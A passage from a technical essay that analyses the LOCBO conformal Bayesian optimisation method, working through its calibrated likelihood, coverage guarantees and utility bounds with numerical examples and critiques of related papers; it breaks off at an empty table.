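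Suppose η = 0.05, α = 0.2 and κ = 2, and ignore the fading. A miss lowers the threshold by 0.12 at the input tried and by 0.04 far away. A hit raises it by 0.03 at the input tried and by 0.01 far away. If the threshold starts at 0.2, two misses and three hits close to the candidate lower it to 0.05 there, so the interval extends about two standard deviations on each side. Far from these trials, the threshold is 0.15 and the interval extends 1.44 standard deviations on each side. Kim and colleagues started with η = 0.005 in their experiments, so the same change would have taken about ten times as many trials.

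A varying threshold suits the surrogate from the first section, which assumed noise of 0.05 everywhere when the true level was 0.02 in the quiet region and 0.12 in the noisy one. For 80 per cent coverage in both, the threshold has to be about 0.33 in the quiet region and 0.02 in the noisy one. But the function g can learn this difference only where there have been trials, so an unexplored region gets little more than the constant c.

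### The calibrated likelihood

LOCBO next turns the interval into a distribution for y. Writing p(y) for the surrogate's predictive density, the calibrated likelihood is

(1 − α) / (U − L) for y inside the interval

(α/λ) · p(y) for y outside it

The calibrated posterior is flat inside the interval and keeps the shape of the GP surrogate outside it, as in the method of Stanton and colleagues. The surrogate puts probability λ outside the interval, so multiplying its density there by α/λ changes that probability to α.

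By symmetry, half of the surrogate's outside probability, λ/2, lies below L. The calibrated likelihood's cumulative distribution at L is therefore

(α/λ) · (λ/2) = α/2

The same amount lies above U, and the three parts add up to 1. LOCBO's bound on utility uses this value at L.

With α = 0.2 and the interval from 0.66 to 0.94, the width is 0.283 and the density inside is 0.8/0.283, or 2.83. This is half the surrogate's peak density of 5.64 at the mean. The correction multiplies the density in the tails by 0.2/0.0455, or 4.4, which raises the chance of a reading below 0.6 from 0.23 to 1.0 per cent.

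Oddly, the density is higher just outside the interval than inside it. Just outside, it is 4.4 times the surrogate's density of 0.76, or 3.36, compared with 2.83 inside, so a reading of 0.655 counts as more likely than one of 0.80. With α = 0.2, this happens whenever the interval extends more than about 1.8 predictive standard deviations on each side.

The value α/2 also comes from the formula rather than from a measured frequency. LOCBO counts misses without recording which side they fall on. If they all fall below L, readings are below L 20 per cent of the time, but the calibrated likelihood gives this a probability of 10 per cent. Quantile recalibration would detect the mismatch because it counts each side separately.

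The formula works only when the threshold λ(x) is between 0 and 1, but a run of misses can push it to zero or below. The interval then covers every possible reading, and the flat part has infinite width. The long-run coverage guarantee of online conformal prediction depends on such rounds, so an implementation has to handle them separately, perhaps by setting the acquisition value to zero, as Stanton and colleagues do.

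### From readings to scores

The denoising step, which LOCBO takes over from Stanton and colleagues, converts the calibrated likelihood into a posterior for f(x). It asks what the GP would conclude about f(x) after each possible reading y′, then averages the answers:

calibrated posterior = ∫ p(f(x) | data and y′) · p_α(y′) dy′

where p_α is the calibrated likelihood. One can compute the average by sampling. Draw a hypothetical reading y′, update the GP as if y′ were real, draw a score from the updated posterior, and repeat. At the candidate, y′ = 0.66 leads to a posterior with a mean of 0.73 and a standard deviation of 0.035, while y′ = 0.94 leads to a mean of 0.87 with the same standard deviation. The hypothetical readings never enter the real data.

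If the hypothetical readings came from the surrogate's own predictive distribution, the average would be exactly the original posterior, so denoising has no effect unless calibration alters that distribution.

For the candidate, w is one half, and the variance of the calibrated posterior is

(1 − w)s² + w² · (variance of y′) = 0.00125 + 0.25 × 0.0111 = 0.0040

The standard deviation of f(x) rises from 0.050 to 0.063, and that of the reading rises more, from 0.071 to 0.105. Kim and colleagues also give a closed-form expression for the posterior, but the expression as stated adds the noise variance to the updated variance of f(x), while their proof does not. The stated expression would give a standard deviation of 0.081 instead of 0.063, so it is safer to use the integral.

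LOCBO averages the utility over this posterior to get each input's acquisition value, then tries the input with the highest value. The real reading then updates the GP and the threshold. At the end, the algorithm returns the input with the highest reading.

### What the posterior still takes from the GP

Calibration can show that too many readings fall outside the surrogate's intervals, but not why. At least three different errors lead to the same interval at the candidate, from 0.66 to 0.94. The surrogate may report half the true uncertainty about f, or half the true noise at this input, or its estimates may all be exactly 0.1 too high, with all the misses below the interval. In each case about 80 per cent of readings fall inside the interval, so LOCBO leaves the threshold unchanged and produces the same posterior. The table compares this posterior with the correct answers, and the last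 column uses a best score so far of 0.75.

| Distribution of f(x) | Mean | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 0.80 | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| LOCBO's calibrated posterior | 0.80 | 0.063 | 0.058 |
| Correct, if the uncertainty about f is doubled | 0.80 | 0.100 | 0.070 |
| Correct, if the noise is doubled | 0.80 | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| Correct, if every estimate is 0.1 too high | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

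LOCBO's posterior is too narrow in the first of these cases and slightly too wide in the second. In the third, its mean is wrong, and the correction raises the expected improvement even though the correct value is zero. Widening can't shift the mean, because both the interval and the calibrated likelihood are symmetric around the GP's mean.

In the first case, the weight w is wrong. The GP still assumes that f(x) and the noise contribute equally to the spread of the readings, so it passes on only a quarter of the added variance. If the standard deviation of f(x) is 0.1, w should be 0.8, and the same calibrated likelihood would then give a standard deviation of 0.095, close to the correct value.

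The shortfall is most serious in the tail, which matters for safety. With a true standard deviation of 0.1, the chance of a score below 0.6 is 2.3 per cent. The chance is 0.003 per cent under the surrogate and 0.013 per cent under LOCBO's posterior, so the correction closes almost none of the gap. An engineer who used this posterior to decide whether the candidate is safe would still underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 150.

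Denoising helps least when the surrogate is most overconfident about f. Suppose the surrogate reports a standard deviation of 0.01 for f(x) when the correct standard deviation is 0.1, and the noise is 0.05 as assumed. LOCBO can still learn the right interval for the readings, which extends 2.8 predictive standard deviations on each side. But w is only 0.04, because the GP attributes nearly all of a reading's deviation from its prediction to noise, so the standard deviation of f(x) rises only from 0.0100 to 0.0106.

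Repeated readings at the same input could separate these cases, since averaging them reduces the noise but not an error in f. LOCBO's threshold does not use that information, because it depends only on whether each reading fell inside its interval.

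## How often the true function falls outside the calibrated set

LOCBO calibrates its intervals on readings rather than on the true scores, f(x). Kim and colleagues give an upper limit on how often readings fall outside their intervals, which holds for any function and any noise. From this they derive an upper limit on how often f(x) falls outside, which holds if the noise is not too lopsided. At the settings in their own experiments, both limits exceed 100 per cent.

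### The limit on missed readings

For a run of T rounds, the first result is

share of readings outside their intervals ≤ α + β′/√T + κ

where α is the target miss rate, κ is the strength of the local adjustment, and

β′ = 2/η₁ + 4√(κGD)/(η₁ρ) + 2(2κ + 1)

Here η₁ is the first update rate and ρ sets how fast old local adjustments fade. G is the steepest slope of the local adjustment as one moves away from a trial, and D is the largest distance of any input from the origin. The update rate has to shrink as η₁/√t. *Localized Adaptive Risk Control* (Zecchin and Simeone, 2024) introduced the localised rule and proved this result.

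The term β′/√T allows for the threshold λ(x) starting far from the right value. The algorithm may then need many misses to correct it, and a small update rate slows the correction. Kim and colleagues obtain the 2 in 2/η₁, the first part of β′, by taking 2 as the largest possible conformity score. The score is a probability, so 1 would be enough, which would halve this part. The second part of β′ arises because local adjustments can make the threshold differ widely between inputs, and the third allows for overshooting.

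The last term, κ, does not shrink as the run gets longer. It arises because old adjustments fade, which moves the threshold even without a hit or miss. The local part of the threshold can be as large as κ/ρ, and each round removes a fraction ρη of it. Fading can therefore move the threshold by up to κη per round, and the proof counts all of this movement as possible extra misses.

A more direct count avoids that term. The constant c in the threshold never fades, so it keeps an exact record of hits and misses. If c falls below −κ/ρ, the threshold is negative at every input, the intervals contain every possible reading, and c has to rise. If c exceeds 1 + κ/ρ, every interval is empty and c has to fall. With the same shrinking update rate, the excess of the miss rate over α is then at most

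(1 + 2κ/ρ + η₁) / (η₁√T)

which tends to zero. The miss rate therefore does settle at or below α in the end, even with localisation, although a small ρ can make the wait very long.

Zecchin and Simeone used κ = 1 to calibrate forecasts of electricity demand. At that setting, their theorem allowed every forecast interval to miss the actual demand, but coverage still converged to the 90 per cent target over tens of thousands of readings.

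### From missed readings to missed scores

Suppose the true score lies below the interval, f(x) < L(x). If the noise is zero or negative, the reading is no higher than f(x), so it lies below the interval too. If f(x) lies above the interval, noise of zero or more leaves the reading outside on that side. Let b be the smaller of the chances that the noise is at least zero and at most zero, taken at whichever input makes it smallest. Whenever the interval misses f(x), it then misses the reading with probability at least b, so

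P(reading outside) ≥ b · P(f(x) outside)

and dividing by b gives

P(f(x) outside) ≤ P(reading outside) / b

Guille-Escuret and Ndiaye (2024) proved this in *From Conformal Predictions to Confidence Regions*. Kim and colleagues apply it to every round and average, which gives their second result:

average probability that f(xₜ) is outside ≤ (α + β′/√T + κ) / b

If the noise has a median of zero, b is one half. With α = 0.2, the limit is then 40 per cent even if κ = 0 and the run is long enough for β′/√T to vanish.

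The spread of the noise does not matter. Normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in one region and 0.12 in another still has b = 0.5. Skewed noise is worse. Exponential noise shifted to have a mean of zero is positive only 37 per cent of the time, which raises the limit to 54 per cent. If an experimenter runs each trial twice and records the better reading, the recorded noise is negative only when both noise values are, so b falls to 0.25 and the limit rises to 80 per cent. If the readings are always too high, b is zero and there is no limit.

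Pion and Vazquez point out that guarantees for f generally require a model of the noise. If every reading were 0.1 too high, for example, the data would look exactly like accurate readings of a function 0.1 higher. The condition on b is a weak noise model, since it doesn't specify the shape of the noise distribution or even require a finite variance. But users must know b, and Guille-Escuret and Ndiaye warn that a wrong value makes the results unreliable.

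### Why the noise has to be fresh

The derivation also requires the noise in each new reading to be independent of the choice of input and of the interval there. The algorithm can use any rule to choose x from past readings, because f(x) is already either inside or outside the interval before the trial runs. If f(x) is outside, fresh noise pushes the reading further out with probability at least b.

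This argument fails when noise persists between trials. Suppose a sensor is equally likely to read 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, and its error stays the same for the whole run. Before the run, the noise is balanced, with b = 0.5. But after enough trials, the surrogate will have learned the shifted function. If its intervals extend less than 0.1 on each side, they can contain every reading but never f(x). A batch of material used in all of a day's experiments could cause the same problem.

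### Why f is usually missed less often

If the surrogate is right, the true score f(x) falls outside its intervals for readings less often than the readings do, because readings also contain noise. For the candidate in the running example, the 80 per cent interval for a reading runs from 0.71 to 0.89. It misses 20 per cent of readings but only 7 per cent of true scores.

Guille-Escuret and Ndiaye used simulated linear functions to compare how often conformal intervals cover the true function f with how often they cover the noisy readings. They tested two conformal methods, two training-set sizes and three kinds of noise, with 1,000 trials of 1,000 test points for each of the twelve combinations. In every combination, the intervals covered f at least as often as they covered the readings. With 100 training points, normal noise and the simpler method, they covered 96.8 per cent of the true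 values and 90.9 per cent of the readings. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) also finds that calibrating on noisy data usually gives conservative coverage of the true values, except in some cases of adversarial noise.

The factor of two is needed only when the intervals are unevenly calibrated. With zero-median noise, an interval that has more than a 50 per cent chance of containing the reading must also contain f(x). For the intervals to miss f(x) in 40 per cent of rounds but the reading in only 20 per cent, they would have to lie just above or just below f(x) in those 40 per cent of rounds, so that about half the readings fell inside. In the other 60 per cent of rounds, they would have to contain every reading.

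Even with online calibration, the true function can still fall outside the calibrated set more often than intended. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) studies a related problem in classification, where some labels are replaced at random. Small prediction sets cover the true labels more often than intended, but very large sets cover them less often, because a random label is likely to fall inside a large set and count as covered. With ten classes and a target error rate of 10 per cent, coverage drops below the target when sets average more than nine labels.

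If the noise distribution is known, the limit for large misses is lower than the general 40 per cent. Suppose the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.05. When f(x) is at least 0.05 below L(x), the reading falls outside at least 84 per cent of the time. With α = 0.2 and no other terms, such misses can therefore occur in at most 24 per cent of rounds on average. For misses of 0.1 or more, the limit is 20.5 per cent. An engineer who can tolerate a score slightly below L(x) then has a better guarantee than the general formula gives.

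Counting misses above and below the set separately also helps. LOCBO counts them together, so all of the permitted 40 per cent could be scores below L(x). With the quantile recalibration of Deshpande and colleagues, if 10 per cent of readings fall below the lower quantile in the long run, and the noise is fresh with zero median, then at most 20 per cent of true scores fall below that quantile.

### The theorem and the experiments

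The table compares the theorem's requirements with the settings Kim and colleagues used in two of their tests. One test maximises a two-dimensional function with many local peaks, and the other tunes the antennas and transmission power of a simulated radio network. The last two rows give the contribution of 2/η₁ alone, where 1 means 100 per cent of rounds.

| | Theorem | Two-dimensional function | Radio network |
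|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds, T | Any | 50 | 250 |
| Target miss rate, α | Any | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Local strength, κ | Any | 4 or 5 | 2 |
| Update rate in round t | η₁/t^0.5 | 0.005/t^0.05 | 0.005/t^0.005 |
| 2/η₁, divided by √T | – | 56.6 | 25.3 |
| Same term, adjusted for the slower decay | – | 9.7 | 1.6 |

A share of rounds cannot exceed 1, so κ alone makes the limit meaningless in both tests, and the other terms are even larger. With κ = 4, the second part of β′ adds about 176,000 in the two-dimensional test, mainly because it divides by both η₁ = 0.005 and ρ = 0.004.

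The update rates also shrink more slowly than the theorem requires, but the proof by Zecchin and Simeone extends easily to any rate of the form η₁/t^w with w below 1. A slower decay improves the limit, since the threshold can still move late in the run, but the adjusted values in the table are still above 1. The direct count without κ is not enough for the two-dimensional test either. With κ = 4, it would take about nine million rounds to bring the excess below 10 percentage points.

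A small update rate is also a practical problem, because a badly overconfident surrogate could miss on every trial before the rule widens the interval enough. If the threshold starts at 0.2 and there is no local adjustment, even 50 misses in 50 readings would lower it only to about 0.03, widening the interval from 1.3 to 2.2 predictive standard deviations on each side. With κ = 4, about eleven misses at the same input bring the threshold there to zero. Localisation therefore speeds up the correction where the algorithm keeps sampling, although a larger κ makes the theorem's limit worse.

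*PromptShift-CRC* (2026) provides independent evidence on the size of the updates by testing Zecchin and Simeone's rule on synthetic data streams. With their default initial rate of 1, coverage was 89.6 to 89.9 per cent, which met the target. At a rate of 0.1, coverage was only 84 to 87 per cent. Kim and colleagues started at 0.005, although their rate decayed more slowly and their scores were on a different scale. Their experiments measured the quality of the inputs the algorithm found, not its miss rate, so they do not establish whether the intervals reached their target.

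### Where the misses can fall

Even when the limit is below 1, it applies to an average over rounds, so the misses can cluster. With an average miss probability of 20 per cent over 50 rounds, the interval could miss f(x) in all of the last ten, when the algorithm is concentrating on the inputs it ranks highest.

If the engineer picked a round at random, the probability that its interval missed f would equal the average over all rounds. LOCBO instead returns the input with the highest reading. Because this choice is subject to the optimizer's curse, the guarantee for a random round does not apply, and the input the engineer uses may have a much higher miss probability than the average.

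The second result also averages over possible noise, so a single run can exceed it. A standard inequality for sums of random events gives a limit for individual runs. With 200 rounds, fresh zero-median noise, α = 0.2 and no other terms, there is a 95 per cent probability that f falls outside the calibrated set in fewer than 57 per cent of rounds.

Zecchin and Simeone give a medical example of how much miss rates can vary between data sources. They calibrated a model that outlines tumours in images from five sources, aiming to miss 10 per cent of the tumour area on average. With a single threshold for all images, the model missed 8 per cent of the tumour area in new images from one source and 32 per cent in those from another. The general cause, according to *ReCIRC* (2026), is that the same threshold can mean a low risk for an easy input and a high risk for a hard one.

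A local threshold reduced this unevenness in the tumour test by marking larger areas in images from the hardest source, while the marked areas for the easier sources stayed about the same size. But the theorem behind this improvement assumes that inputs are independent draws from one distribution, which is not how an optimiser chooses them. It also allows the miss rate to exceed α by more in smaller regions. Zecchin and Simeone note that no method can keep the miss rate below α at every input unless it makes further assumptions or gives uninformative sets.

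### Errors in density ratios

The offline method of Stanton and colleagues has no start-up term, but errors in the density ratios it uses to weight past readings directly reduce its coverage. Suppose a promising region contains 10 per cent of past inputs and will receive 50 per cent of the next ones, but the estimated ratios imply only 30 per cent. The guarantee then holds for a mixture of inputs that gives the region 20 percentage points too little probability, so the miss rate can rise by up to 20 percentage points, from a target of 20 per cent to 40.

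*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) bounds the expected loss of coverage by the average absolute error in the estimated ratio over past inputs. In this example, the correct ratio is 5 in the promising region and 0.56 elsewhere, while the estimates are 3 and 0.78. The average error is 0.4, so this bound is twice as large as the direct one. The paper caps very large ratios, estimates the error that the cap introduces, and raises the target coverage to compensate. This works only when the correction is smaller than α, since the target coverage cannot exceed 100 per cent.

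Exact ratios would not remove all the uncertainty. The usual guarantee averages over possible sets of past data, so coverage for the data actually collected may be lower. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) compares results on this gap. If no ratio exceeds B and there are m past readings, then with probability 1 − δ the gap is at most of order B√(ln(1/δ)/m). Ignoring the constant factor, B = 5, m = 50 and δ = 5 per cent give a bound of 1.2, which is uninformative because the gap cannot exceed 1.

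The standard weighted method also assumes that past readings are independent of the next input, but an optimiser uses past readings to choose that input, and better ratios cannot correct for this. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) extended the method to a single round of such choices. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) proved in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that a valid version exists even for data that an algorithm collects over many rounds. They describe the most general version as "exceedingly impractical to compute", but derive workable algorithms for some specific ways of choosing inputs.

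## Bounding actual utility by the estimated expected utility

An optimiser tries the input with the highest acquisition value a(x), its estimate of the expected utility. If the surrogate is wrong, the actual utility may be much lower than this estimate. Deshpande and colleagues prove a bound on the shortfall for forecasts with calibrated quantiles, and Kim and colleagues prove one for LOCBO. Both bounds are weak because they multiply the gap between the estimate and the highest possible utility by a large factor. The direct bound on utility, u(x, L(x)), fails in the same cases and is never lower than the bounds from these theorems.

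### A Markov inequality for calibrated forecasts

Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average. If the average is m, the quantity is at least r times m with probability at most 1/r, since otherwise the large values alone would make the average exceed m. If the average loss is 0.2, a loss of 1 or more has probability at most 1/5.

The inequality assumes that the average and the probability come from the same distribution. An optimiser can only estimate the average loss from its own forecast, while the actual losses depend on the real system. Deshpande and colleagues show that calibration is enough to bound the actual losses using this estimate. Their theorem requires a non-negative loss that is monotone in the outcome y. It also requires quantile calibrated forecasts, which means that for every p, a share p of outcomes falls at or below the forecasts'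 p quantile in the long run. Then, for any r above 1, the actual loss reaches r times its estimate in at most a fraction 1/r of rounds in the long run.

The proof applies Markov's argument to each forecast. Suppose the loss falls as y rises, as it does when y is a score. Let m be the estimated loss in some round (assumed positive), y the actual outcome, and F(y) the probability that the forecast gave to outcomes at or below y. Every outcome in that range has a loss of at least loss(y), and no outcome has a negative loss, so

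m ≥ loss(y) · F(y)

If the actual loss is at least r times m, this gives F(y) ≤ 1/r. The outcome is then at or below the forecast's 1/r quantile, which calibration ensures happens in at most a fraction 1/r of rounds. If the loss rises with y, the same argument applies to the upper tail.

The proof holds however the algorithm chose its inputs, because calibration is measured on the outcomes at those inputs. For a finite run, the online rule's calibration error must be added to the bound on the share of rounds. With an update rate of 0.05 and 200 rounds, that error is up to 10.5 percentage points, so the actual loss can reach ten times its estimate in up to 20.5 per cent of rounds instead of 10 per cent.

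### From losses to utilities

A lower bound on utility requires a highest possible utility, u_max. The loss is then the distance from it, u_max − u, and the theorem states that

u(x, y) ≤ u_max − r(u_max − a(x)) in at most 1/r of rounds

If the utility has no maximum, a high average could come entirely from rare successes. An input with a 1 per cent chance of a huge improvement and a 99 per cent chance of none may still have the highest expected improvement. Applying the theorem directly to a non-negative utility such as expected improvement only limits how often the actual improvement is much larger than the estimate, whereas a guarantee needs to limit how often it is much smaller.

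With u = f and noise ignored for now, the candidate in the running example has an estimated score of 0.8. The highest possible score is 1, so the estimated loss is 0.2. By the theorem, in a long run of rounds with this estimate, at most half can score 0.6 or less, and at most a fifth can score 0. These limits cannot be improved using the average alone. For example, if every forecast gives an 80 per cent chance of a score of 1 and a 20 per cent chance of 0, and these probabilities are right, the average is 0.8 and a fifth of the rounds score 0.

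But the optimiser has the whole forecast, and the proof uses more of it than the theorem does. A loss of r times the estimate can occur only when the outcome is at or below the forecast's 1/r quantile, so that quantile is itself a lower bound with the same failure rate. If the candidate's forecast is normal with a standard deviation of 0.05, its 10 per cent quantile is 0.74. Calibration then limits scores below 0.74 to about a tenth of rounds, while the theorem with r = 10 limits only scores below −1, which are impossible anyway.

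With noisy observations, the theorem limits losses calculated from the reading y and not from the true score f(x).

### Losses that change direction, and inputs chosen badly

The theorem extends a result from *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020), which assumes that inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. That paper's limit for forecasts that are calibrated on average is 2/r, twice the theorem's limit, because the paper allows the loss to rise with the outcome for some inputs and fall for others. For example, a buyer of a stock loses when the price falls, and a seller loses when it rises.

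The higher limit is sometimes necessary. Suppose every forecast of a price is uniform between 0 and 1, and a trader buys and sells equally often. The price always lands uniformly in the lower half of the range when the trader buys and in the upper half when the trader sells, so the forecasts are calibrated over all rounds. If the trader loses 1 whenever the price lands in the worst quarter of the range for that trade, the estimated loss is 0.25. The actual loss is four times this estimate in half of all rounds, which is twice the limit of 1/r = 1/4. Deshpande and colleagues prove the 1/r limit separately for utilities that rise with the outcome and utilities that fall with it, so it holds only if the direction stays the same throughout the run. Bayesian optimisation with a utility that always rises with f meets this condition.

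The earlier paper also shows that calibration guarantees can fail when inputs are not random. In its example, a bank uses calibrated credit forecasts, and at most 25 per cent of the customers it approves are unqualified. This guarantee assumes that applicants are typical. If the only applicants are customers whose credit scores the bank overestimates, it loses money on every approval. The optimizer's curse creates the same problem in Bayesian optimisation.

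A stronger property, individual calibration, would give the limit 1/r at every input. But the paper proves that no test on a finite data set can confirm this property for a non-random forecaster. When inputs are continuous, the data contain at most one outcome for each input, which is not enough to check a distribution.

### Why calibration does not make the average exact

Quantile calibration does not guarantee that the estimated utility is right on average. If it did, the Markov-type limit would hardly matter. Deshpande and Kuleshov claim in a February 2023 draft that if a model is quantile calibrated, the average forecast of any non-negative monotone function of y equals its true average. A counterexample with two equally likely contexts is enough to refute this.

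| | First context | Second context | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Uniform on 0 to 1 | Uniform on 0 to 10 | – |
| True value | U, with density 2u | 10U, with density 2(1 − u) | – |
| Share of outcomes below the forecast's p quantile | p² | 2p − p² | p |
| Predicted mean | 0.5 | 5 | 2.75 |
| True mean | 0.67 | 3.33 | 2.00 |

In both contexts U lies between 0 and 1. The forecasts are too low in the first context and too high in the second. In the first, 1 per cent of outcomes fall below the 10 per cent quantile, and in the second 19 per cent do, so the average is 10 per cent. The errors cancel in the same way at every other level, so the forecasts are quantile calibrated. The errors in the means don't cancel, because values in the second context are ten times larger. If y is a gain, the forecasts overstate it by 37.5 per cent on average.

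The draft's proof relies on a different assumption, that whenever the model gives a probability p that the outcome will exceed some level, the outcome exceeds it with probability p. Gneiting and Resin (2021) call this threshold calibration in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*. This assumption makes the average exact, but it does not follow from quantile calibration. In the two contexts, the average forecast probability of a value above 0.5 is 72.5 per cent, while the true probability is 82.6 per cent.

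The 2024 paper by Deshpande and colleagues omits the claim and keeps the Markov-type theorem, although its appendix still relies on the claim when discussing expected improvement. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (2024) also presents the inequality as its result for quantile-calibrated models.

Even forecasts whose mean is correct on average can give the wrong expected improvement. Gneiting and Resin describe an "unfocused" forecast and show that its quantiles are calibrated. The forecast is an equal mixture of the true distribution and a copy shifted up or down by a coin toss. Suppose the candidate's true score is normal with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the shift is 0.1. The forecasts have the right mean on average because the upward and downward shifts cancel. But if the best score so far is 0.75, their expected improvement averages 0.066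 when the correct value is 0.054, because an upward shift adds more to it than a downward shift removes.

The theorem can also show how wrong the average could be. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, there is no noise, and every forecast has a mean of 0.8. Adding up the theorem's limits over all values of r gives a minimum for the average score:

1 − 0.2 · (1 + ln 5) = 0.48

Some calibrated forecasts reach this minimum. In one example, each round has its own value of p, and these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When p is at least 0.2, the forecast gives probability p to scores at or just below 1 − 0.2/p and the rest to a score of 1, and the outcome is the highest of the lower scores. In the round with p = 0.5, the forecast gives even odds of about 0.6 and 1, and the outcome is 0.6. When p is below 0.2, the lower scores are all close to 0 and have a total probability of 20 per cent,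 and the outcome is the score at the p quantile. The quantiles are calibrated because the outcome is at the forecast's p quantile in every round, but the actual scores average only 0.48. Real forecasts are unlikely to fail in such a contrived way, but a calibration test on quantiles would not detect this failure.

### What would make the average exact

*Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) reviews which kinds of calibration imply which others. Marginal calibration is the kind needed for a fixed function of the outcome. It requires the average forecast probability of an outcome at or below any level to equal the actual frequency of such outcomes. The average forecast distribution then matches the actual distribution of outcomes, so both give the same average for any fixed function. Pion and Vazquez point out that marginal calibration is fairly easy to check, because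 both sides of the condition are averages over the data.

Marginal calibration follows from auto-calibration, which requires outcomes to follow the forecast distribution in every group of rounds with the same forecast. The 2023 draft calls auto-calibration "distribution calibration" and correctly proves that it makes the average of a fixed function exact. Resin and colleagues describe it as the strongest kind of calibration that depends only on forecasts and outcomes, but say it is hard to check unless the outcome has only two possible values.

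Expected improvement is not a fixed function, because the best score so far changes during the run. Suppose the forecast is 0.9 and the true score is 0.7 in half the rounds, and the two values are swapped in the rest. Marginal calibration holds. But if the best score so far is 0.7 whenever the forecast is 0.9, and 0.9 whenever the forecast is 0.7, the estimated improvement averages 0.1 while the actual improvement is always zero.

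Decision calibration addresses this problem. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) defines it as the condition that a decision rule's estimated expected loss equals its true expected loss, for every loss function and decision rule in a chosen class. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) studies the condition for nonlinear losses. However, the 2021 paper warns that the equality applies to the average loss over random draws from a population, not to individual decisions. An optimiser would need it to hold for the inputs it chooses, which are not random draws.

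### LOCBO's theorem and its assumptions

Kim and colleagues prove a theorem that bounds the actual utility by a multiple of LOCBO's acquisition value, without claiming that this value is exact. The bound applies to the true score f(x), even when readings are noisy. The theorem requires two assumptions in addition to the conditions behind the limit on missed scores.

- Utility. The utility rises with f(x) and has a finite maximum. Subtracting the maximum makes the utility zero at best and negative otherwise.
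- GP conservativeness. If the algorithm adds a reading y at x to its data, the updated GP must give a probability of at least ε that f(x) is below y. This has to hold for every data set, every input and every possible reading, with the same positive ε.

Under these assumptions,

u(xₜ, f(xₜ)) ≥ 2a(xₜ) / (αε)

holds with an average probability, over the rounds, of at least 1 minus the limit on missed scores. Since a(xₜ) is zero or negative, dividing it by the small number αε/2 pushes the bound further below zero.

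The proof compares the acquisition value with the utility at an arbitrary score f′. Let G be the cumulative distribution of the calibrated posterior for f(x), and let H be the cumulative distribution of the calibrated likelihood for y.

1. The acquisition value is the average of u(x, f) over the posterior. The utility is never positive, so leaving out all scores above f′ can only raise the total:

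   a(x) ≤ ∫ u(x, f) p_α(f) df, taken over scores up to f′

2. By monotonicity, every score in that range has a utility of at most u(x, f′). The range has probability G(f′), so

   a(x) ≤ u(x, f′) · G(f′)

3. Denoising averages the GP's conclusions over hypothetical readings y′. Leaving out readings above f′ can only lower G(f′). For each remaining reading, y′ ≤ f′, so the updated GP gives f(x) ≤ f′ at least as much probability as f(x) ≤ y′, and that is at least ε by assumption. Therefore

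   G(f′) ≥ ε · H(f′)

4. The calibrated likelihood puts probability α/2 below L(x). If f′ is at or above L(x), then H(f′) ≥ α/2 and G(f′) ≥ αε/2.

5. Since u(x, f′) is not positive, replacing G(f′) in step 2 with the smaller number αε/2 can only raise the right-hand side. This gives a(x) ≤ u(x, f′) · αε/2, or u(x, f′) ≥ 2a(x)/(αε).

6. Now let f′ be the true score f(x). The bound can fail only if f(x) < L(x), which is a miss. Averaging the miss probability over the rounds gives the theorem.

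Like the Markov-type theorem, this one depends on a tail of the posterior. If the posterior gave substantial probability to scores with a very negative utility, the average utility could not be close to zero. The theorem's lower bound on that probability is αε/2.

### How strong the bound is

With α = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, αε/2 is 0.05, so the theorem multiplies the acquisition value by 20. We define the utility as u = f − 1, which is zero at the highest possible score. The candidate's estimated score of 0.8 then gives a = −0.2, and the bound is −4. The score cannot be negative, so the utility is always at least −1 and the bound gives no information. The bound would exceed −1 only if the estimated score were above 0.95.

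For a utility with any other maximum, the bound becomes

u(x, f(x)) ≥ u_max − 20(u_max − a(x))

Kim and colleagues used expected improvement in their experiments. This utility does not strictly meet their assumption, because a GP allows arbitrarily high scores and the improvement therefore has no maximum. In the running example the score cannot exceed 1, so we can cap the improvement at 0.25 when the best score so far is 0.75. LOCBO's posterior gives the candidate an expected improvement of 0.058, which is 0.192 below the cap. The bound is then 0.25 − 20 × 0.192 = −3.6, which is uninformative because an improvement is never negative. The bound is positive only if the expected improvement exceeds 95 per cent of its maximum, or 0.2375. With little uncertainty, that would require an estimated score of about 0.99.

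An optimiser is unlikely to obtain such estimates until it has almost solved the problem. Early in a run, when a guarantee would be most useful, the distance to the maximum is usually much more than a twentieth of the whole range.

A higher α reduces the factor but allows more misses. With zero-median noise, a long run and no local adjustment, the limit on the fraction of missed scores is 2α. Setting α to 0.25 gives a factor of 16 and a guarantee for half the rounds, while setting it to 0.5 lowers the factor only to 8 and leaves no rounds guaranteed. So with ε = 0.5, no choice of α gives a useful bound unless the acquisition value is less than an eighth of the range below its maximum.

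The bound also depends on knowing the maximum. Kim and colleagues set it to zero "without loss of generality", which is correct for the proof, but overestimating the maximum makes the bound much weaker. If the engineer knew only that scores could not exceed 2, the candidate's estimated distance from the maximum would be 1.2 instead of 0.2, and the lower bound on its score would drop from −3 to −22.

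With the settings in Kim and colleagues' experiments, the limit on missed scores exceeds 100 per cent, so the theorem guarantees nothing even when the acquisition value is close to the maximum.

### Why no positive ε exists

The value ε = 0.5 is also too optimistic. The GP update formulas give the exact value of the probability in the assumption. A reading k predictive standard deviations below the posterior mean is y = μ − k·s_y, where s_y = √(s² + σ²) as before.

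The update gives the reading a weight of w = s²/s_y², so the new mean is μ − wk·s_y and the new standard deviation is sσ/s_y. The reading lies below the new mean by

(1 − w)k·s_y = kσ²/s_y

Dividing this distance by the new standard deviation gives kσ/s. The updated GP's probability that f(x) is below the reading is therefore

ε(k) = Φ(−kσ/s)

The reading is so low that, under the GP, noise accounts for much of the drop and the true score is probably higher. The table gives the probability for noise of 0.05.

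| Reading | s = 0.05 | s = 0.025 | s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
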